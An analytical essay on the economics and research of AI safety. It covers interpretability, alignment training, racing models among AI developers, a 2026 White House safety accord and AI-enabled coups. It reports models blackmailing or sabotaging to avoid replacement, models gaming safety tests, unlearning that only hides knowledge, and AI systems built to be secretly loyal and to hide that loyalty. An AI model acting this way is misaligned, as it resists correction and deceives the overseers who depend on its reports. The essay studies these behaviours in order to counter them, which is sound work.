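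Cammarata now thinks roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, but in 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, as do definitions. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on how many weak activations a researcher counts and how broad "one job" can be. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other sea voyages has several jobs only under a strict definition.

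Readable neurons may still be too numerous to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's two papers, measured how many neurons 23 open-weight models needed for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, a researcher would have to work out how about 286,000 contributions combined to produce one token.

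Another reply is that a description that works on the ordinary text researchers use may fail in the strange situations that matter most for safety. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people wanted interpretability partly to explain new and unexpected behaviour.

Both sides could be right, because their claims are about different things. Individual neurons in current open-weight models seem much easier to understand than most researchers believed, but understanding them doesn't yet explain a model's decisions. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test tools built on neurons, so repeating their prediction test with such tools would be a good way to check whether the new work helps.

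In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to find a weakness in "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who relied on testing the model's answers could have published the parameters of a model that still contained instructions for cyberattacks. Discovering this before release is a practical benefit, and it didn't require understanding the whole network.

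### Alignment training that carries over, and training that doesn't

A developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment training has to generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model learned that its operators planned to replace it or that its goal was in danger, and could act unethically to prevent this, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of trials.

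The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI system behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. The rate fell much further when the AI system in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for its choice. The most efficient training used a different situation, in which a person faced the dilemma and asked the AI system for advice.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
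|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well in the scenarios, but only the advice carried over well to other situations. It gave the best overall result on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training directly on a test can therefore leave a safety team worse off, because the team can no longer use the test to detect the problem,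 most of which remains.

Other indirect methods worked too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AI characters. A large, carefully made collection of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of them had anything to do with blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Giving the model descriptions of software tools during safety training also helped, even though it never needed to use them. The earlier training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and the model hadn't applied what it learned from them when working as an agent.

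Seven months later Lindsey, who like Kutasov works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Their findings conflict less than they first appear to, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training generalised poorly, and reached the better methods after trying many variations.

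Their success also depended heavily on the final step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. No theory would have predicted that this step mattered so much. The researchers worked mainly with small and medium-sized models from 2025, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues take up that problem in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, where they ask whether rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations leads to good behaviour elsewhere.

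The same good behaviour can follow from different values, which is part of the difficulty. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how each was meant to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models generalised to different values, and a developer who looked only at the final stage of training could not have explained why. The experiment also suggests a remedy, since developers can choose the earlier documents.

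### Whether better safety scores only reflect better models

More capable models understand instructions better, so their safety scores might rise without any progress in safety research. Researchers can rule that out by starting from the same model each time, but not by comparing this year's model with last year's. Kutasov and colleagues changed the training text and cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment improved safety scores while general ability stayed about the same. Greater general ability can't explain those results, though it may well explain some of the improvement that developers advertise from one product to the next.

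Models' familiarity with the tests is a more serious problem. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models refused more harmful requests on safety tests after reading texts about how safety evaluations work. This suggests that a model can score better by recognising a test. Kutasov and colleagues sensibly guarded against this by using models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. A company testing its newest model usually can't do the same, because descriptions of the well-known tests are widely available online.

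### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main example of alignment research that has clearly made AI systems more useful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The method made chatbots much better products, which brought money and talent into capability research.

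Interpretability could have similar effects. If a model can do without most of its weak activations, engineers may find a way to run it more cheaply. In Cammarata's account, the reverse has also happened, when engineers changed the design of networks to make them learn better and accidentally made them easier to interpret.

Fixing a fault can also bring a more capable model to market sooner, as fixing GPT-6.1 Astra's deception probably would have. This is a benefit if the fix works, but if it only improves the test results, customers get a more capable model with the same fault.

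How much a safety project speeds up capability research matters more than whether it does so at all. If a project makes capability research 10% faster, the danger at that moment rises by at most 10% in Gan's model of catastrophic risk, so the project still reduces danger on net if the new knowledge cuts it by more than about 9%. To reduce risk overall, the cut would have to be somewhat larger, because faster progress leaves less time for other safety research. The outcome also depends on how developers respond, since some may use safer methods as a reason to move faster.

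The objection that alignment research also advances capabilities is a good reason to avoid some projects, but not to stop funding the field. Audits for concealed objectives and tests of whether unlearning has worked give capability researchers little help, while general methods for making models follow instructions help them a lot. Few studies have measured either effect directly, so funders have to judge case by case.

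### "Neither solvable nor sufficient"

Großmann makes a more basic objection to the common idea that researchers will one day solve alignment and AI development can then safely continue. The objection rests on three connected reasons.

Human values don't provide a single fixed target. People disagree, their values change, and AI systems may themselves change what people want. Harm alone also doesn't show that a system was misaligned. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, its users would have been delighted. It would be odd to call the system misaligned decades later because other people had misused the invention.

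The second reason is that nobody can guarantee good behaviour in every situation. Großmann cites a proof that, for sufficiently general AI systems, no procedure can always determine whether a system has a given alignment property. A finite number of tests can't provide a guarantee either. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 passes in a row, the rate could still be one in 1,000. An agent that carried out a million tasks a day could then fail 1,000 times a day, even if the tests were perfectly representative of its work.

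Finally, systems that are safe individually can cause harm together. Großmann cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents became both better at achieving their goals and less aligned. Alignment also doesn't address some harms at all. If a user intends to seize power, for example, an AI system that reliably does what the user intends is more dangerous than one that doesn't.

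These are good arguments against expecting a permanent solution, but much weaker ones against paying for the research. A company doesn't need a complete theory of human values to stop its agents from hacking other companies. The impossibility proofs concern the worst case among all possible systems, and Großmann agrees that researchers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. Cutting a failure rate from 22% to 1% is worthwhile even if nobody can prove that it is zero. Großmann still regards alignment as an important way to control risk and wants it to complement political and institutional measures.

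If alignment is a continuing task, like computer security, funders should expect to pay for new tests and monitoring with each generation of models. They should also be wary of any developer that says it has finished the task.

### What a dollar buys when AI systems do the research

AI systems have already made some of this work very cheap. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about $1 to $2, so the $1 million that might pay for one researcher and their compute for a year would buy at least 500,000. Weaker AI investigators ran successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price. Their conclusions might be less interesting, but the experimental results were equally valid, because the researchers measured the model's behavior rather than relying on the investigator's opinion.

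Chen and colleagues compared AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 with 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to reduce the same alignment faults. The agents' best methods beat the humans' methods, and starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't improve their results. The humans would probably have done better with several months to develop their ideas. But a funder who wants to reduce a fault that a public test already measures should now consider paying for compute before another salary.

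The gain is smaller for research as a whole, because some of it is hard to automate. Let *a* be the share of a project's cost that AI systems can take over, and suppose they do that part *k* times more cheaply. The cost of the project falls to

(1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*

of what it was. If AI systems take over half of the work at a hundredth of the cost, the project costs just over half as much, and a dollar buys about twice as much research. If they take over 90%, a dollar buys about nine times as much. Making the agents cheaper still would add little in either case. What matters is how much of the work still needs people.

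Much of that remaining work is checking. Chen and colleagues could rely on public tests, but they cite a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people can't supervise well, because mistakes would go unnoticed. Even with a mathematical proof, the check that Resolution is counting on, people still have to decide whether the theorem's assumptions fit a real AI system.

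Automation also lowers the cost of capability research, possibly by more than it does for alignment research, since it is often easy to tell whether a program runs or a model scores higher. Alignment research could become much cheaper and still fall further behind. Reliable ways of checking safety research are therefore a better investment than they used to be. A good new test for concealed objectives, for instance, would let thousands of agents work on a problem they can't usefully work on today. The test would have to include faults that arose in ordinary training, and researchers would have to keep part of it secret from the agents, which could otherwise learn to pass it without fixing the faults.

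## How the number of developers changes the pressure to race

The strongest argument against having several AI developers is that rivals push each other to hurry. A developer that delays a release to make it safer bears all the disadvantages of the delay, but its rivals share the benefit, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. If each extra developer adds to the pressure to hurry, a single project might be safer than several competitors, even if they can all use the same safety research.

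Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the argument into a simple model in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, but a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster. Extra teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Hostility between teams can too, because a team that fears a rival's victory will take more risk to prevent it. The danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind knows that taking a little less care could put it ahead.

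The teams in that model choose once and can't react to each other. Economists returned to the problem in 2026 with models that give more detail on how many competitors are too many and when rivals might hold back.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they collectively put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

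In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, firms still race, even though their haste makes the expected value negative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five equal firms are racing to build AGI, which is worth $300 billion to the winner, and that a catastrophe would cost every firm $500 billion. If the probability of catastrophe is 40%, the expected value of winning is 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 500, or −$20 billion, so a firm with no rivals would choose not to build AGI. But a firm that drops out of the race still faces the catastrophe its rivals may cause, an expected loss of $200 billion. If it stays in, its one-in-five chance of the prize reduces the expected loss to $164 billion. All five firms would prefer to cancel the race, but no firm gains by dropping out on its own.

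UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this explains why some AI executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. This also gives them an honest reason to ask for regulation, since a limit on every firm would relieve the pressure on their own firms.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating deployment as an option that a developer can use now or later. Rivals deploy despite a negative expected value under a range of conditions that the paper calls the "suicide region". Competition makes them deploy earlier than is best for society, and that gap narrows only as safety research nears completion.

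Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical market size. Below that size, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work alongside capability research. Above it, they make a catastrophe more likely. Restricting every firm's compute could therefore make AGI less safe if there are only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

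How cautious the developers are also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, even though it adds a competitor, because private firms may respond by being more careful. A firm that can credibly commit to going slowly can have the same effect.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) added rivals to Gan's earlier model of how developers should divide their compute during the takeoff period. As before, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, and 5% goes to safety research. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all of them.

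The central quantity is *V*, the value of a month. It measures how much the total danger over the period, *H*, falls if every developer takes one month longer. A *V* of 8% means that another month lowers *H* by 0.08, not that it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 8 percentage points.

Suppose one of *N* equal developers considers arriving a month later. It accounts for only 1/*N* of the danger, so its delay lowers *H* by *V*/*N*. It has to weigh this reduction against two losses.

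The first loss comes from discounting, because income is worth less when it arrives later. Gan sets the monthly discount rate *r* at 0.25%, or 3% a year.

The developer also becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. In Gan's model each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5 and raises a developer's chance in a three-way race from one third to 55%. If all the developers start level, arriving a month later lowers one developer's chance of winning by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². The prize is only part of what the companies are worth, because each also has some value whoever leads. If π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, the month costs the developer κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* as a fraction of its expected value. (This π has nothing to do with circles.)

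The developer therefore accepts the delay if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the point at which racing developers settle:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the threshold that another month of safety has to meet. It includes *Nr* because a developer loses a full month's interest but counts only one *N*th of the danger it prevents. The other term is the business the developer could lose to its *N* − 1 rivals. In Gan's main calculation, *V* is larger when developers move faster, so a higher threshold means a faster race.

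A rule that sets the same research share for every developer removes both problems. The developers take all the danger into account because they slow down together, and one of them still wins the prize, so the group loses only *r* by delaying. The rule that maximises their joint value has *V* = *r*.

### Two, three and four developers

Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times as much as each company's other value, so π is 3/(3 + *N*). For three developers, π is one half and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The same calculation gives 5.0% for two developers and 10.6% for four.

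| | Hurdle for another month | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth developer changes nothing, because four already put every chip they don't use for safety into capability research. If *N* is 1, the hurdle is *r*, so a single developer would choose the same slow pace as the common rule. Going from four developers to three lowers the probability by 6 percentage points, from three to two by 22, and from two to one by 47. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last merger, which would also give a single organisation control of the technology.

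That merger would have to include foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the calculation. If all the American developers merged, the new company would still compete with China's. In Gan's calibration, a three-month lead, about what the best closed models have over the leading Chinese open-weight one, multiplies the leader's odds by only 1.25, so a rival that far behind at the end of the takeoff period would still have a 44% chance of winning the prize. RAND, an American policy research organisation, also built a formal model of the international race to AGI, and expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration.

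The 6% probability of catastrophe under a common rule also depends on developers almost stopping capability research and taking nearly six years over a period that could last a year and a half. The best rule that delays the end of the period by no more than 12 months would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe, only slightly lower than with two racing developers. Capping capability research at 5% of compute, as the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum shares would do, would reduce that probability to 40%.

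Restraint by one developer achieves much less. If only one of the three follows the common rule's 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the improvement from binding all three.

Whether rivals slow down when one developer does depends on the number of developers, *N*. If one developer slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each company's other value, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers this threshold is zero, so the rival matches some of the restraint whatever the size of the prize. The threshold rises to three with three developers and eight with four. This is some reason to prefer a small industry, even if the developers don't merge into one.

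### Which assumptions matter

Gan didn't find out that three developers create a 75% risk. The 75% is the same assumption as in Gan's earlier study, and Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would put 50% of their compute into capability research. The calculation shows how the risk would change from that starting point with a different number of developers or different rules. Other assumptions give quite different results for the same three developers:

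| Assumption changed | Three racing developers | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| Prize is a quarter of industry value, not half | 49% | 6% |
| A head start matters half as much | 49% | 6% |
| A head start doesn't affect who wins | 12% | 6% |
| Takeoff takes 36 months at full speed | 66% | 4% |
| Catastrophe has a 25% probability at full speed | 25% | 4% |

The row in which a head start doesn't matter is the most helpful to supporters of plural development. Three developers with no prize to race for would be almost as cautious as three under a common rule. If the prize is removed first, Gan attributes more than 90% of the difference between racing and the common rule to it. But if each developer first has to count all the danger from its own research, the prize accounts for only 39%, because the prize and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. The average of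 the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the danger at full speed is 25%. Policies that made it easier for customers to switch to a later product would reduce the prize for arriving early without removing any developer.

In Gan's model, a rule that slows AI development is of little use without safety research, because delay helps only through what researchers learn in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would just mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems. *V* would then be negative at every speed, and even developers bound by a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

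The model also requires a reasonably long takeoff period. If it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes three developers settle at 50%, and with κ unchanged, they go as fast as they can.

Adding developers could also change the danger in ways the main calculation ignores, because it assumes that four developers moving at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two. Gan reran the calculation with each developer adding a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle for four developers then falls to about 8.0%, slightly below the hurdle for three, so each races a little less hard. But there are more of them, and the total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five.

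The result for four developers is the hardest to take literally, because they put 95% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, leaving nothing for customers. This doesn't hurt them in the model, since Gan counts only what the companies are worth after the takeoff period, but real developers need customers' money to pay for their chips. Real developers also react to events, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some of its training although Anthropic was close behind. Gan's developers choose one research share and keep it throughout. The model is best read as an argument that more rivals competing for a large prize have less reason to wait. It doesn't establish that a fourth developer would add six points of risk.

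### How a faster race uses up part of a safety gain

Suppose better methods make safety researchers 25% more productive. If developers kept to the same speed, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 63%. But they speed up, because safety knowledge has already removed more of the danger and another month of delay would now remove too little to be worthwhile to them. They raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the probability falls only to 66%, and about 3 of the 12 percentage points of improvement are lost.

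| Productivity of safety research | Probability at the old speed | Probability after developers speed up | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The race doesn't make safety research pointless, because most of the gain remains. Doubling the research's productivity still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 44%. (The share given back is lower than in the row above partly because developers have reached the 95% limit and can't go faster.) Cutting back on the research would be dangerous for the same reason. If it became a quarter less productive, developers would also race at the limit, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 89%.

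A funder should allow for this response when judging whether a project is worth its cost. If the response cancels between a quarter and a third of every gain, research has to be between a third and a half more effective to achieve the same final reduction in risk. That loss is serious, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about how much the research reduces risk before developers respond.

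Requiring developers to do more safety research has a similar effect. If every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing developers would put the other 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 54%. If they also followed a common limit on speed, it would be 4%. Safety research and a speed limit therefore work better together, although the 4% figure again depends on developers being willing to wait for years.

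### When rivals have less reason to race

In Gan's model, one way to end the race without merging developers or limiting their speed is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead because they would all work from the same knowledge. Each developer's research would bring everyone's arrival forward and increase everyone's danger in the same proportion. The hurdle would fall to *r*, and the developers would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Spillovers, which already discourage companies from paying for safety research, would also discourage them from racing on capabilities.

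This result assumes complete and immediate publication, which no frontier developer practises. Delaying publication by a few months, or keeping any research private, would restore part of the head start. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. Open-weight releases fall well short of complete publication because they don't include the research behind the next model.

Variety in technology could also weaken the race. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that can either release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing a product shows whether it is safe, and an unsafe one can be withdrawn. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market.

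Being first is most valuable when both products turn out to be safe, because a rival whose product is unsafe leaves the market and is no longer a competitor. Suppose each product has an 80% chance of being safe. If their faults are unrelated, both are safe 64% of the time. If they always share the same faults, both are safe 80% of the time. Similarity therefore makes an early release more tempting, and Choi and colleagues find that it makes a race to the bottom more likely. An industry of near-identical developers would face competitive pressure but have little technical variety. How often today's models share failures is a separate, empirical question.

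Similarity can also make firms wait too long. If private testing reveals little, each firm may wait for the other to release and learn from what happens. Both may then hold back products that they would have released to maximise their joint profit. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the firms go from racing to waiting too long, until eventually holding back is right whether or not they compete. These results apply better to faults that a company can discover and address by withdrawing the product than to a permanent loss of control.

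Choi and colleagues would use liability to make firms' joint interests match society's, but they don't recommend making a firm pay for all the harm it causes. Because a firm receives only part of the benefit of its product, full liability would make it too cautious. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for one third of the harm. Even the right level of liability wouldn't stop a race, because each firm would still want to be first. Stopping the race would take a smaller first-mover advantage, more varied technology or direct regulation.

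Two rivals may also slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, while safety research raises a threshold at a constant rate. Nothing goes wrong while both firms stay below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a danger that grows with the distance above it.

The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that expects its rival to race gains little from holding back, because the rival's progress would expose both to the danger anyway.

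The basic comparison is between danger and profit. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the safety threshold, profits grow at *g*(α − β). Keeping to the threshold is at least as profitable when the danger from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is at least

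(1 − *g*)(α − β).

If racing would make profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at 40% of the firms' top speed, that rate is 6% a year. Faster safety research lowers the rate and makes restraint easier, but a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

Firms speed up when safety research improves in both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's. The results seem to conflict because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see exactly how far they can safely go. Real developers have no such threshold, because nobody can yet measure safety reliably enough to set one. Besides improving individual models, research on how to measure safety could therefore give rivals a threshold at which both have reason to stop.

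Developers would also have to see whether their rivals had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Developers do keep their strongest models internal, so outside assessors working inside several companies could help by confirming what each has built. Openness is more useful when developers can respond to what they see. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information made the race worse, but teams could use it only to decide how much safety to give up and had no later chance to match a rival's restraint.

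### People in a simulated race

Formal models assume that people pursue their interests consistently, an assumption that experiments can test. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company developing a technology and chose every round between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more in the short term. After five rounds, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

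The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or if the players tied, each won 50. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points on average. In a nine-round game with a maximum setback risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win the race with only a 7% risk of a setback, and earn about 103 points. But if both always chose Unsafe, they would tie, each with a 60% risk, and expect only about 27 points.

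People often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%. The experimenters had predicted that a maximum of 90% would make players more careful than one of 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor of a player's next choice. In the fullest analyses, if the two were level and the player had last chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by 1.8 to 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. People worry about the same pattern in AI races, where one competitor's shortcut leads to another's.

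The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74, so players who were behind took more risk. That result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and wasn't significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance, and the findings are associations, not proven causes.

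The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the number of developers, because every race had two players. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas a real catastrophe would hurt rivals and outsiders. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) extended the game to as many as five players, but the players were AI models. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, and trivial changes to the required answer format could alter their choices. The result is a reason to doubt that adding a competitor always has the same effect, but it is poor evidence about how companies behave. No experiment has yet tested Gan's central prediction with human groups of different sizes.

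### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The United States has so far chosen voluntary safety checks over a limit on the speed of AI development. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

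Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal systems that monitor its models' alignment and dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biology;
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the results.

The outside auditor and the board committee could matter most, because an internal team can find a problem and still be overruled on what to do about it. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other organisations.

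But the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, three racing developers would therefore face the same 8.3% hurdle after signing as before. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more or better safety research, though the companies would offset part of the gain by speeding up. Even if audits led every developer to raise its safety share to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

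The audits might help in a way that Gan leaves out, by convincing companies that the danger is greater than they had thought. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this could move two rivals from racing to restraint. Audits could also show each company that its rivals weren't hiding a more capable model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so a rival may learn nothing from them.

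The six signatories also don't include Amazon, which develops Ergo, or any Chinese company. A limit on development speed that covered only the signatories would leave these rivals free to catch up. Nvidia did sign, but it sells chips to frontier developers, so its signature doesn't restrain another competitor.

The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use these meetings to discuss a common limit, although competition law might restrict what they could agree on. They also write that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. This would make the checks compulsory, but each company would still decide how fast to develop AI.

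## What a single developer could do with its power

Merging developers would reduce the pressure to race, but it would leave one organisation in control of the most capable AI systems. Many supporters of having several developers think this is the greater danger. They fear that whoever ran that organisation could take over a country, and that nobody else would be strong enough to resist.

### From a technical lead to political control

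To seize and hold power, even a dictator has always needed soldiers who will fight, officials who will carry out orders and people who will go to work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this dependence on other people. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. A leader whose AI systems could do the soldiers' jobs wouldn't have to persuade them to take part.

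The danger begins when one developer gets far ahead. Rising costs already limit how many organisations can compete, and AI systems that automate AI research could widen the gap. Suppose a rival is three months behind when automation lets the leader progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken two and a half years. It could protect that lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

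Control could also narrow to a few people inside the leading developer. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they may never release the best systems for hacking or weapons design. Many researchers need access to such models today, but if AI systems did the research, a few executives could direct it without anyone else knowing how capable the systems had become.

A developer's AI systems might spread into the army and the government, where they could come to serve one person. During a crisis that left little time for argument, a head of state could openly demand their obedience as commander-in-chief. Or the developer's chief executive could order AI systems to train the next generation to be secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could pass the loyalty on. By the time an army tested the resulting systems, the AI systems that built them might already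 be working to hide the loyalty.

The last step is the coup itself, which could succeed without control of the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A general strike would achieve little against a government whose economy no longer needed the strikers.

| Step | Usual check | How the check could fail | What an equally capable rival could do |
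|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gets far ahead | Competitors catch up | Its AI systems speed up its own research | Keep the lead too small to be decisive |
| A few leaders control its best systems | Staff refuse orders or warn the public | AI systems have replaced the staff | Offer jobs to staff who object, and sell similar systems to everyone else |
| Armies and ministries rely on its systems | Buyers test what they buy | Nobody else has the skill to find a hidden loyalty | Find it and publish the evidence |
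| The leaders order a coup | Soldiers and officials disobey | The systems obey | Supply the systems that defend the government |

An equal rival would therefore help at every step. But Forethought still sees a serious danger with several similar companies, because a president who could force one developer to build obedient military systems might be able to force them all.

The likelihood of the whole sequence depends heavily on the first step. At the end of 2026 the leading developers are still close together. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* gives an economic reason to doubt that any company could pull far ahead of its rivals. Even a leading developer needs outside capital, suppliers and customers, and if it struggles to earn money from AI, it can't keep increasing the compute it uses for research. This is a good argument about companies, but it is weaker for a project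 with a national budget, which wouldn't have to earn anything.

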